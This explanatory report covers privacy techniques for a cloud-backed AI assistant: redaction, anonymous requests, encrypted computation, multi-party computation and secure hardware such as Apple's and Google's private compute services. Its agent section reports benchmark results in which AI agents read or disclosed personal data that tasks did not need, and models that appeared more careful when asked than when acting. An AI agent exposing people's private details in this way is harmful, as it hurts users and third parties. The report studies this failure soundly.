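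The software can delete, generalise or keep each personal detail. It first tests the details one at a time and marks those the model needs. It then starts from the most heavily redacted prompt and restores information in small steps until the answer, with the original details put back into it, is as good as the answer to the full prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were equally good.

The researchers ran this search on 315 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, each with at least three kinds of personal information. When GPT-5 answered the prompts, the software could delete 85.7% of the details and generalise another 8.6%, so only 5.7% had to stay. When a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered them, 69.7% had to stay. This is encouraging for the assistant, which contacts a server in order to use a strong model. On multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, GPT-4.1 could answer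 without 98% of the details. That figure is less impressive, because the researchers used only questions that all nine models had already answered correctly five times in a row.

A product could not run the same search, because checking whether a redacted prompt is good enough requires the remote model's answer to the original, and getting that answer means sending the text the software is trying to protect. The search may also have to test many versions, since five details with three options each allow 243 combinations. A phone would instead have to predict which details are unnecessary. When the researchers asked language models to do this, the models mostly kept too much, often generalising details that they could have deleted. The 85.7% is therefore an estimate of what is possible, and existing redaction tools will probably achieve less.

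The researchers also had two other models guess the missing details from the remaining text. Depending on the dataset, these models recovered 3% to 8% of the deleted details and 6% to 15% of the generalised ones, so deleting is safer than generalising. However, the models were given only one message at a time, while a provider could combine a year of requests from the same account.

### Hiding who sent the request

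A request normally reveals the phone's network address and the user's account. To hide the address, the phone can encrypt the request so that only the provider can read it, then send it through a relay run by another company. That company can see the phone's address but not the text, and the provider sees only the relay's address. This protection fails if the two companies combine their records.

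Hiding the account is harder because the provider wants to know that somebody has paid. The phone can buy a batch of digital tokens that the provider signs without seeing their serial numbers, and spend one on each request. The provider can check its own signature but can't tell who bought the token. It also can't easily link one request to another unless the text reveals the connection. But the provider can no longer remember the user's preferences, and it has more trouble blocking someone who abuses the service.

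Redaction and anonymous requests protect different people, so the assistant needs both. If Dan's request is anonymous but includes Priya's full name and her biopsy, she is still exposed. If the phone removes her name but sends the request from Dan's account, anyone who knows Dan's friends could work out who she is.

### Agents that choose what to read

So far, the phone's software has selected the text for the remote model. An AI agent makes this selection itself as it works. If the user tells a more advanced version of the assistant to "sort out Thursday", the agent might search the messages, open the calendar, look through old emails for the school's number and write to the head teacher. If its model runs on a server, the provider receives everything the agent reads, so the agent can harm privacy by reading too much, even if it never repeats the material to anyone.

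*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents agents as an opportunity for data minimisation. Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, but an agent receives a specific task from its user, and that task could limit the data it uses. The paper also lists three obstacles: an instruction in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it requires, irrelevant information can get into the text the model is working on, and developers may give an agent too much access because they don't know in advance what it will need.

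Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how often agents use data unnecessarily. They run the agents in simulated apps filled with invented personal data. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents private chats or emails and asked them to complete a task on a website. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence, which it should have left out.

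*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether agents choose information that suits the recipient. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list, it sent all twelve, including entries about a plumber and a vet. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set longer tasks across eleven services, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp.

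*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counted what agents read. In one case, an agent needs two laboratory results. It can request only those two fields or the whole patient record, which also includes the patient's national identity number and home address.

| Benchmark by | Failure counted | Agents and tasks | Share of tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Writing an irrelevant private detail on a website | 6 agents, 246 tasks | 10% to 46% |
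| Goel and Gurevych | Disclosing something unsuitable for the recipient | 15 agents, 117 tasks | 14% to 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reading personal data the task did not need | 10 agents, 1,182 tasks | 7% to 52% |
| Guo and colleagues | Sending a protected detail to someone who should not have it | 12 agents, 936 tasks | 33% to 94% |

These rates don't show that agents have become more careless since 2025, or how often they fail in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for situations where other agents disclosed too much, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had already failed. Comparing agents on the same tasks is more informative. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 included the required information in 81% of tasks and disclosed something unsuitable in 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 97% and disclosed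 something unsuitable in 98%.

Newer models still fail often on the hardest tasks. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a failure rate of 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, and 36.9% or 45.0% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the software that connected it to the apps. When Claude Opus 5 attempted every task five times, it failed at least once on 46.0% of them, which matters for an assistant that people use every day. The agents protected obvious secrets best, disclosing on average 17.1% of the credit card details they should have withheld, compared with 76.5% of the booking details. Booking details can be just as revealing, for example when they show an appointment at a cancer clinic.

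An easier test is to ask a model whether sharing a detail would be appropriate, without letting it act. Zharmagambetov and colleagues concluded that this makes models look more careful than they are. In their comparison, GPT-4o has a privacy score of 91.5% when asked, but 45.5% when it carries out the tasks. The comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its scores for agents in action match the paper's task-completion scores. The main results give GPT-4o a privacy score of 63.8% in action. With the scores from the main results, the conclusion holds for the three GPT models, though only just for GPT-4 Turbo. It reverses for the two Llama models, which scored higher in action than in their answers. Asking is therefore unreliable, and can make a model look either more or less careful than it is.

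### Technical limits on agents

*Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, August 2026) argues that purpose limits must be "architected into AI services, and not merely contractual". A privacy notice that allows a company to "assist the user" could permit an agent to do almost anything. Hahn and Alva want developers to restrict the tools an agent can call, the data and memories it can retrieve, and its ability to move data between contexts. They also want developers to decide when the user must confirm an action and whether the company may use the agent's output for training.

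For the assistant, these limits could work as follows:

- **Tools:** the calendar tool answers "free" or "busy" and has no command for reading an event.
- **Accounts:** the agent receives a temporary key that can read one conversation, but can't open the email account or send anything.
- **Memories:** the software labels each memory with the conversation it came from, and retrieves it only for tasks that involve the same people.
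- **Contexts:** the software stops the agent from putting text from a family conversation into a message to an employer unless the user approves.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model can fail to follow an instruction. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to gather unnecessary personal data, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.1 still gathered it fell from 20.6% to 11.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 48.2% to 36.5%. If the tool had returned only the two laboratory results, neither model could have read the home address. These results are good evidence for the approach Hahn and Alva recommend, although the models tested are no longer the newest.

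Limits on moving information between contexts are the hardest to get right. If the agent reads about the biopsy and then writes to the school, the software can't easily detect whether the new message reveals anything about the biopsy. It could label everything the agent writes afterwards as health information, but it would soon block harmless messages or constantly ask the user for approval. Separating memories can also make them useless. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a memory that uses a pronoun for a person named only in an earlier memory. If the software puts the two memories in different compartments, the agent can no longer identify the person.

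The ICO objects to processing data just because they might be useful later, and its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agents, applies the same objection to them. Organisations should select an agent's tools and databases carefully, and can have the agent ask a person before it reads personal information. The ICO compares this to the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. Inside Privacy notes that the report, published in January 2026, expressly says it is neither guidance nor a set of formal regulatory expectations, so a company can't use it as a compliance checklist.

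### Whether a useful assistant needs broad context

Some of the people and organisations the ICO consulted raised the main objection, which is that an agent with more context learns and performs better, and that too little access would severely limit what it can do. An assistant that can't see the email from the school might not realise that Thursday is also the day of the class trip.

Research on agents' memories supports this objection. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested several memory systems, which keep information about a user between conversations and retrieve it for an agent. Rules about what a system may retrieve could reduce inappropriate disclosure, but they also made the agent less helpful. A system that stored nothing would never disclose a secret, but it wouldn't help the agent either. The tests used only chat conversations, so the loss of helpfulness could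 be different for an assistant that works across several apps.

The risks of a long memory can also grow over time. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights completed a series of tasks while its store of personal details grew. After 48 tasks, it had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the details at least once. Special training kept the figure below 5%. That result needs confirmation, because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that many labels in the published test data were blank, which makes results hard to reproduce. Other training can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained to be more helpful may start to bring up remembered details where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

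Other experiments suggest that agents can disclose less without becoming less useful. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to state who the recipient was, and what information was suitable for that person, before writing anything. Among the tasks the agents attempted, the share with an unsuitable disclosure fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of all tasks in which they included the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, but it fell to 22.5% when a separate model removed sensitive text from the finished messages without knowing the task. Redaction without context can therefore remove information that the recipient needs. The agents could still read everything, so the instruction reduced unsuitable disclosures to recipients but did not limit what a remote provider would receive.

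The tasks set by Zhang and colleagues test access more directly, but each could be solved using only data that the researchers had identified in advance as necessary. A developer can't identify the necessary data in advance for every request. Among the ten agents tested, those that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they needed. This might be because capable agents search more widely, but it isn't evidence that the extra reading helped, because the tasks didn't require it.

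Some of the people the ICO consulted suggested that users could give an agent narrow access at first and widen it once the agent proved reliable. The assistant could do the same within a single task. If asked to "sort out Thursday", it could start with the open conversation and the calendar's free or busy times, and ask before searching the email account for messages from the school. A search tool on the phone could then return only those messages, so the assistant would learn about the class trip without sending the rest of the inbox to the provider.

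## Computing on encrypted data

The remote model still needs some text, however carefully the phone selects and redacts a request. With homomorphic encryption, the server can run the model on that text without decrypting it and return an encrypted answer. Only the phone holds the key, so the provider can't read the message about the biopsy, keep a legible copy or train on it.

### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

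A toy example shows how a server can calculate with numbers it can't read. The phone picks a secret key, 1,001. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random multiple of 10, called noise:

3 becomes 52 × 1,001 + 20 + 3 = 52,075

2 becomes 87 × 1,001 + 10 + 2 = 87,099

The server receives only 52,075 and 87,099, and adds or multiplies them without decrypting them. To decrypt a result, the phone divides it by 1,001 and keeps the last digit of the remainder.

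| Operation | Server's result | Remainder | Decrypted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 139,174 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 × 2 | 4,535,680,425 | 276 | 6 |

An attacker could easily break encryption that uses numbers this small, so real schemes use far larger ones. They also need the noise, because without it anyone who collected a few encryptions of zero could find the key by computing their greatest common divisor.

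Noise limits how much the server can calculate. The original remainders were 23 and 12, and multiplying the ciphertexts (the encrypted numbers) produced a remainder of 23 × 12 = 276. If the server multiplies by 87,099 again, the true remainder becomes 276 × 12 = 3,312, which is larger than the key. The phone would then get a remainder of 309 and take its last digit, 9, as the answer. The correct answer is 12, so the last digit should have been 2.

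### Why neural networks are expensive to encrypt

Most recent systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and gives approximate answers. A ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The limit is 13 with the settings in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), and a language model needs far more.

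When a ciphertext can support no further computation, bootstrapping replaces it with a fresh ciphertext of the same value. The server runs the decryption procedure on the old ciphertext using an encrypted copy of the phone's key, without seeing the result. This assumes that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe. Bootstrapping is also slow. Kanpak and Unat estimate that one bootstrap takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, needs 5,890 bootstraps to process a prompt of 128 tokens.

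Many of these bootstraps are due to functions that the server can't compute by adding and multiplying, such as exponentials and divisions. It has to approximate them with polynomials. A simple one for the exponential function is:

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

At x = 1 the polynomial gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, which is close. At x = −4 it gives −5.67 instead of 0.02, so the model would assign a negative weight to a word it should ignore. A longer polynomial covers a wider range but uses up more multiplications. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that non-linear functions took over 70% of the time an earlier system needed to generate a token. They saved time by switching to a second encryption scheme for some functions, such as 1/x, and looking up the values in an encrypted table.

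Computing on encrypted data also takes far more memory. The weights of Llama 3 8B occupy 16 GB at 16 bits each. The provider doesn't need to encrypt them, but it has to convert them into polynomials that it can multiply with ciphertexts, which expands them to 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this to 982 GB. The keys the server needs for its calculations typically add another 10 to 50 GB.

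Careful approximation does not have to make the model worse. In Yu, Soto and colleagues' *Cachemir* (2026), Llama 3 8B with approximated functions scored 71.6% on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 71.3% for the original. The main drawbacks of homomorphic encryption are therefore the time and hardware it requires.

### The cost of reading a prompt

Researchers usually measure how long a model takes to process a short prompt. The next table covers Llama 3 8B and BERT-Base, a small model that classifies text but doesn't write it. The table includes results from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre processors.

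| Model, with 128 tokens | System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | THOR (2025) | One A100 | 602 s |
| BERT-Base | Cerium | One A100 | 66.1 s |
| BERT-Base | TurboFHE | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| Llama 3 8B | Cerium | One H100 | 370 s |
| Llama 3 8B | TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| Llama 3 8B | TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |

The Llama times include processing the prompt but not generating the reply. Using eight processors cuts the wait to about a quarter but more than doubles the total processor time, from 94.5 to 202 seconds, because the processors have to exchange data and wait for each other.

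Ordinary inference is thousands of times faster. To process a short prompt, an H100 has to read the 16 GB of weights from memory once, at 3.35 TB per second:

16 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.005 seconds

The encrypted run on one H100 is therefore up to about 20,000 times slower. This estimate assumes that weights take 16 bits each, that the processor reaches its full memory speed, and that reading the weights takes longer than anything else. Real software is slower than this ideal. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for an unencrypted prompt on an H100, which would make the encrypted run about 3,000 times slower.

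Neither ratio accounts for ordinary servers processing several people's prompts in one pass through the model's weights. Encrypted systems are less able to do this. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) reports tests that processed encrypted requests one at a time because a single request already filled most of the processor's memory.

Generating an encrypted reply costs more than processing the encrypted prompt, which costs about 8 cents if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Even 8 cents per prompt is a lot for a free app, but processing two prompts a day would cost only about $5 a month.

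### Writing the reply

Cachemir speeds up text generation by storing encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, which take about 17 GB for a text of 1,024 tokens. Generating each token with Llama 3 8B on one A100 takes 1.61 minutes, so an 80-token summary would take more than two hours.

Even this may be optimistic. Yu, Ding and colleagues rebuilt Cachemir to compare it with ROSETTA, and their version took 8.16 minutes per token on the same type of processor, while ROSETTA took 5.18. At ROSETTA's speed, the summary would take almost seven hours. Both papers estimate the time for a full run by adding up the timings of separate parts of the model. At $3 an hour for the processor, one summary would cost between $6 and $21.

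Either the phone or the server also has to choose each token. If the phone does it, the server sends back encrypted scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the phone decrypts them, picks a token and returns it encrypted. Kanpak and Unat calculated that a client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They built a system that chooses the tokens on the server, so the phone can disconnect until the text is ready. On one H100, their system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each further token.

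Much of that time could be avoidable. Generating a token takes 1,072 bootstraps at 0.37 seconds each, which account for about 395 of the 544 seconds. TurboFHE takes 0.019 seconds per bootstrap on the same type of processor, although with different settings. If the server could run bootstraps that fast, they would take about 20 seconds in total.

Choosing words on the server can also corrupt the text. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word, then multiplies it by a table of the numbers that represent each word. Because the calculation is approximate, the list might contain 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 instead, and the result is a blend of the chosen word and its neighbours in the table. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo et al., 2025) points out that these neighbours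 are usually unrelated. In Llama 2's table, "connection" sits between the German word "zurück" and "Active". In one example, the errors built up until the model repeated "MS" over and over. The paper reduces the damage by rearranging the table to put words with similar meanings next to each other.

### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation avoids most of this arithmetic by dividing the data between two or more servers, so that none of them can read it alone. Like the masks in secure aggregation, each piece looks random. Suppose the phone wants to hide the numbers 7 and 5, and the servers keep only the last two digits of any result:

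| | First server | Second server | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62 | 45 | 07 |
| 5 | 31 | 74 | 05 |
| 7 + 5 | 93 | 19 | 12 |

Each server adds its own pieces without contacting the other. Multiplication requires them to communicate. Before the request arrives, they receive pieces of two random numbers and their product, say 3, 4 and 12. They then reveal to each other only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, and combine these with the random numbers:

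7 × 5 = 12 + (4 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 35

In the real protocol, the servers also hold the 3, the 4 and the 12 in pieces, so they cannot work out the 7 or the 5 from the differences. The servers need new random numbers for every multiplication. Comparisons and other non-linear functions require more exchanges or more preparation.

The preparation can involve more data than the calculation itself. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers ran BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, on 128 tokens in 3 seconds. They exchanged 2.4 GB of data and used 37 GB of keys prepared in advance. Huang and colleagues note that such keys work only once, so the servers need a new set for each message. They also found that the amount of data exchanged largely determines the price, because cloud companies charge by volume. Sending 2.4 GB takes 34 seconds at 70 MB per second, the slowest connection speed they considered.

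Larger models remain slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that a three-server system called PUMA took about 5 minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights. It also found that most tests stop at models the size of BERT.

Long texts are harder still, because a standard language model compares each token with the others, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, used a model that instead reads a text in sequence and updates a summary of fixed size. They combined homomorphic encryption for the large multiplications with secret pieces for the non-linear functions. On one A100, a classifier with 84 million weights processed 128 tokens in 4.4 minutes and 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes, an increase of about 18-fold for a text 16 times as long. Its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the same model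 without encryption, but it only sorted documents into categories and didn't write text.

In FESC, the user's device is one of the two parties, so a phone would have to handle the traffic, which came to 4.7 GB for 128 tokens and 73.8 GB for 2,048. At 100 megabits per second, a phone would take over six minutes just to transfer the data for one short message, and it could use up a monthly data allowance in a day.

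With two servers, the phone only has to send each one its pieces, but the user has to trust the operators not to collude. If the operators combine their pieces, they can read everything, and the user cannot detect it. Huang and colleagues consider it less realistic to put both servers in one building under one provider, even though this would make the connection much faster. Servers run by independent companies in different places offer better protection, but the calculation takes longer.

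*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive method for models whose weights are public. The user's device disguises each number by adding a mask before sending it. If the number is 7 and the mask is 50, the server receives 57. The server multiplies 57 by a weight of 3 and returns 171, and the device subtracts 3 × 50 to get 21. The server does hardly any extra work, and the device computes the non-linear functions itself.

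The drawback is that the device has to exchange data with the server, and wait for its reply, after every large multiplication. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. If each layer needs four exchanges and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds over a mobile network, a phone waits at least 6.4 seconds per token, or more than eight minutes for an 80-token summary. That is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but Merbaum and colleagues tested the private version only between processors in a data centre, where the delays are tiny.

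### What the provider can still see and do

Encryption hides the text of a request, but the provider still sees that it was sent, and from which account and network address unless the phone hides these separately. Jayashankar and colleagues' system also does not protect the length of the input, the number of generated tokens or the choice of model. A provider that offered a separate model for medical questions would learn that the user had a medical question. The phone could pad every request to the same length and always ask for 80 tokens, but each extra token would take minutes.

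The provider can also keep the encrypted message, and anyone who steals the phone's key years later can decrypt any copy that still exists. The app has to protect decrypted results too. CKKS answers contain small errors, and Kanpak and Unat cite an attack that can recover the key from these errors if the server obtains the exact decrypted numbers. A crash report that included those numbers could therefore let the server recover the key.

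Most of these systems assume that the server follows the agreed procedure, even if it studies everything it receives. A dishonest provider could run a smaller, cheaper model than it advertises, or one it has altered to give bad advice, and homomorphic encryption wouldn't reveal this. A separate proof can show which model ran, but the time this takes varies widely. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the time of an ordinary, unencrypted run. According to Merbaum and colleagues, Anthropic's FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 400 billion weights. Maverick can check the server's multiplications and hide the text at the same time.

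### Which tasks are affordable now

Homomorphic encryption works best for tasks with few multiplications in a row. Suppose the assistant wants to check a sender's number against a company's confidential list of suspected scammers. If the list has three entries with risk scores of 4, 9 and 7, and the phone wants the second score, it sends encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0. The server computes:

0 × 4 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 7 = 9

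The server returns the encrypted 9 without learning which entry the phone requested. This takes one round of multiplication and no bootstrapping, but the server has to process every entry, so a longer list requires more computation.

Small, specialised models are also feasible. Cerium classified a 32-by-32-pixel image in 0.62 seconds on one H100, with the same accuracy as the unencrypted model. Designing the model for the task can reduce the overhead further. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes servers that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. Hiding the drug, the protein and the weights with a common protocol would have made each server send 481 MB per prediction. The system hides only the drug, uses a small model designed around that choice and has a more efficient protocol for comparisons. Together, these changes reduced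 the traffic to about 0.5 MB.

| Task | Cost with encryption | Practical now? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a score in a short list | No bootstrapping | Yes |
| Classify a tiny picture | 0.62 s on one H100 | Yes |
| Classify a short message with BERT-Base | 15 s on one H100 | Only if the answer can wait |
| Read a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B | 94.5 s on one H100 | Rarely |
| Write an 80-token summary with Llama 3 8B | 2 to 7 hours on one A100 | No |

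Another reason not to use encrypted inference for the assistant's summaries and drafts is that a recent phone with plenty of memory can run Llama 3 8B locally. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 GB and produces several tokens a second. The maker wants a remote model only when it needs a much stronger one, which would usually take even more computation to run under encryption. Encrypted inference makes more sense when the model or the data can't be on the phone at all, as with the confidential list of scammers.

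Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. The time to process a Llama prompt on one H100 fell almost fourfold between Cerium in December 2025 and TurboFHE in November 2026. Not every new system is equally fast. In September, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt. But its code is open source, and it was 4.5 times faster than THOR on the same model and hardware.

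TurboFHE ran THOR's algorithm on the same type of processor, so most of its gain on BERT came from better software. Its gain on Llama came mainly from a better algorithm, since TurboFHE and Cerium each took about 10.6 seconds per layer when both ran Cerium's algorithm on one H100.

If generating text also became four times faster every year, the time per token would fall from 97 seconds to a tenth of a second in about five years. This guess rests on one year of progress in a related task, and speedups from fixing inefficient software can't be repeated. Custom chips may help, but nobody sells them yet, and simulations suggest a limited gain. Jayashankar and colleagues used eight ordinary Nvidia processors and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest simulated design's speed.

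Privacy advocates are therefore right that computing on encrypted data takes too much processing for an assistant that writes text, but they are wrong to extend that objection to lookups and small classifiers. When a draft needs a strong remote model, the assistant's maker can instead use secure hardware, which runs the model at close to normal speed but requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer.

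## Processing data in secure hardware on a provider's servers

A server with secure hardware still decrypts the message about the biopsy, but only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In cloud services, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete software system whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The model works on unencrypted data, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

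The phone needs a way to tell a protected server from an ordinary one falsely presented as protected. Attestation is meant to provide this. The server's hardware signs a statement about which software the server is running, and the phone checks the statement before it sends anything.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Dan asks the assistant for a better reply to Priya's message about the biopsy. In a typical design, the request would go through these steps:

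1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. The server also creates a public key, which encrypts messages, and a private key, which decrypts them and stays in protected memory.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. It uses a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
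3. Dan's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the message with the public key from the statement and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
5. The server decrypts the message in protected memory, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply.
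6. The software deletes the message and the reply without writing either to a log.

The signed statement has to include the server's public key. Otherwise a dishonest operator could send the phone a genuine statement from a protected server, along with the public key of an unprotected one.

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. If an approved version copied every message to a file, its fingerprint would still be on the list and Dan's phone would still send the message, so somebody has to examine the software. Providers can also record every approved version in a public log that nobody can secretly edit, so they can't give one person's phone a special version without leaving a trace.

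### Who the user still has to trust

Even if every check succeeds, Dan and Priya depend on several parties they will never meet:

| Party | How it could expose the message | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A design flaw, a hidden way to copy data, or a stolen signing key | Outside research, and checks that involve more than one manufacturer |
| Whoever approves the software | Approving a version that keeps or forwards messages | A public log and published software |
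| Data-centre staff | Attaching equipment to a server, or replacing parts | Guards, tamper switches and hardware inventories |
| Reviewers | Missing a fault, or seeing only what the provider shows them | Several independent reviews |
| The relay's operator | Combining its records with the provider's to identify the user | Contracts, and keeping the two companies separate |
| The maker of the phone's software | Skipping the checks, or sending a second copy elsewhere | Researchers who examine the app and its traffic |

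An ordinary cloud service requires trust in most of these parties, and also in the administrators whom secure hardware is meant to shut out.

The chip makers are the hardest party to avoid trusting. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), points out that the chip running the model has to see the data. Its designers could therefore always add a hidden channel that copies the data out.

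### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024 Apple introduced a service for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and laptops. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for it:

| Requirement | What Apple promises | Some of the ways it enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | To use the data only to answer the request, and keep nothing afterwards | The software deletes the request, and a restart makes anything left in storage unreadable |
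| Enforceable guarantees | To rely on technical limits, not policies | Servers run only code that Apple has signed, and equipment outside them can't decrypt requests |
| No privileged runtime access | To give staff no way around the protections, even in an emergency | The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | To prevent attacks on a chosen user without a broad attack on the service | A relay hides the user's address, and only some servers can decrypt each request |
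| Verifiable transparency | To let outsiders check that the software in use is the software they inspected | Devices accept only versions listed in a public log |

Non-targetability limits the damage if an attacker takes over a few servers. Suppose the service has 10,000 servers, the attacker controls one of them, and each phone encrypts its request so that any of 50 servers can read it. The attacker could then read about 0.5% of requests, but couldn't arrange for a particular person's to be among them.

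Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server. It therefore takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, and checks it again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple also publishes an independent auditor's reports on whether its controls worked throughout the period examined.

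Apple promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of listing it in the public log, or sooner if relevant updates become available. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outside researchers could inspect it, although Apple could not later remove it from the log unnoticed. Researchers also receive only part of the source code, and hidden faults are harder to find in the finished program alone.

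In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers handle the service's most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and agents that use tools. The model runs on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The main processors, made by Intel, protect the virtual machines with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Google's Titan chip helps verify that each server starts correctly. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also developed software to manage the virtual machines and made it open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

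Apple kept its five requirements and still approves all of the service's software. It also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors.

Adding vendors reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose each of two vendors has an independent 1% chance of a serious security failure. If an attacker can forge a statement only when both fail, the chance of forgery is 0.01%. But if a flaw in either vendor's chip could leak the message, the chance of a leak is almost 2%.

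Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview period. On 6 July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* that some iOS 26 apps were already using Google's servers. iPhones now show the user a permission request before sending data there. Dan can refuse this request, but Priya will never see it.

### Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing

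Google built a similar service for its Gemini models. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the phone sends a request through an outside relay, with an anonymous token to show that it may use the service. The request passes through servers protected by AMD's secure hardware, SEV-SNP, to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google considers the protection on its TPU servers comparable to an ordinary trusted execution environment. Nobody can log in to them, and the service discards the data when the user's session ends.

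Google's system differs from Apple's mainly in who checks the attestation. An Apple device itself compares the server's fingerprint with the public log. In Google's system, as Anderson and colleagues explain, the phone encrypts its request with a Google public key. Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking that server's attestation. Dan's phone would therefore rely on Google to check Google's servers.

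| | Apple's own servers | Apple's service on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run the model | Apple | Nvidia | Google |
| Protection on the main processors | Apple | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| What outsiders can inspect | The log, the programs and some source code | Apple has promised to publish all the programs | Fingerprints of the programs, with more access planned in November 2025 |

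Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues note in *TDXRay* that Meta also uses trusted execution environments for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta calls the system Private Processing. When a user asks for AI help with a chat, a server receives text that end-to-end encryption would otherwise keep from Meta. The privacy of the other person in the chat therefore depends on the secure hardware, even if that person never uses the AI features.

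### What NCC Group found

Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute in 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September. They used 15 of those days to prepare and review the public summary.

The review did not cover AMD's secure hardware or the phone apps that use the service. These are large omissions, because AMD's hardware protects the servers that receive and route each request, and the apps control what data is sent.

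The consultants also had to take some things on trust. To check that a crashing program left no copy of its memory behind, they watched on a shared screen as Google crashed three programs. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services, but had little background information about many of them.

Anderson and colleagues rated three of their 11 findings as medium risk, four as low risk and four as informational, meaning that they posed no immediate threat. An attacker could use two of the medium-risk findings to overload a program with messages, which could interrupt the service but would not reveal anyone's data.

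The third medium finding affects privacy. A phone identifies itself to one Google server to get its anonymous token, then sends the request to another. If Dan were the only person using the service at that moment, Google could use the timing to link the request to him. The consultants thought this would be difficult to exploit with many users online, but that Google was unlikely to detect an attempt.

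One of the less serious findings was that the software did not verify a complete record of how the phone and server had set up their encrypted connection, which might make some attacks possible. Google and a relay company could also identify users by combining their records, which the consultants thought would most likely happen because of a court order.

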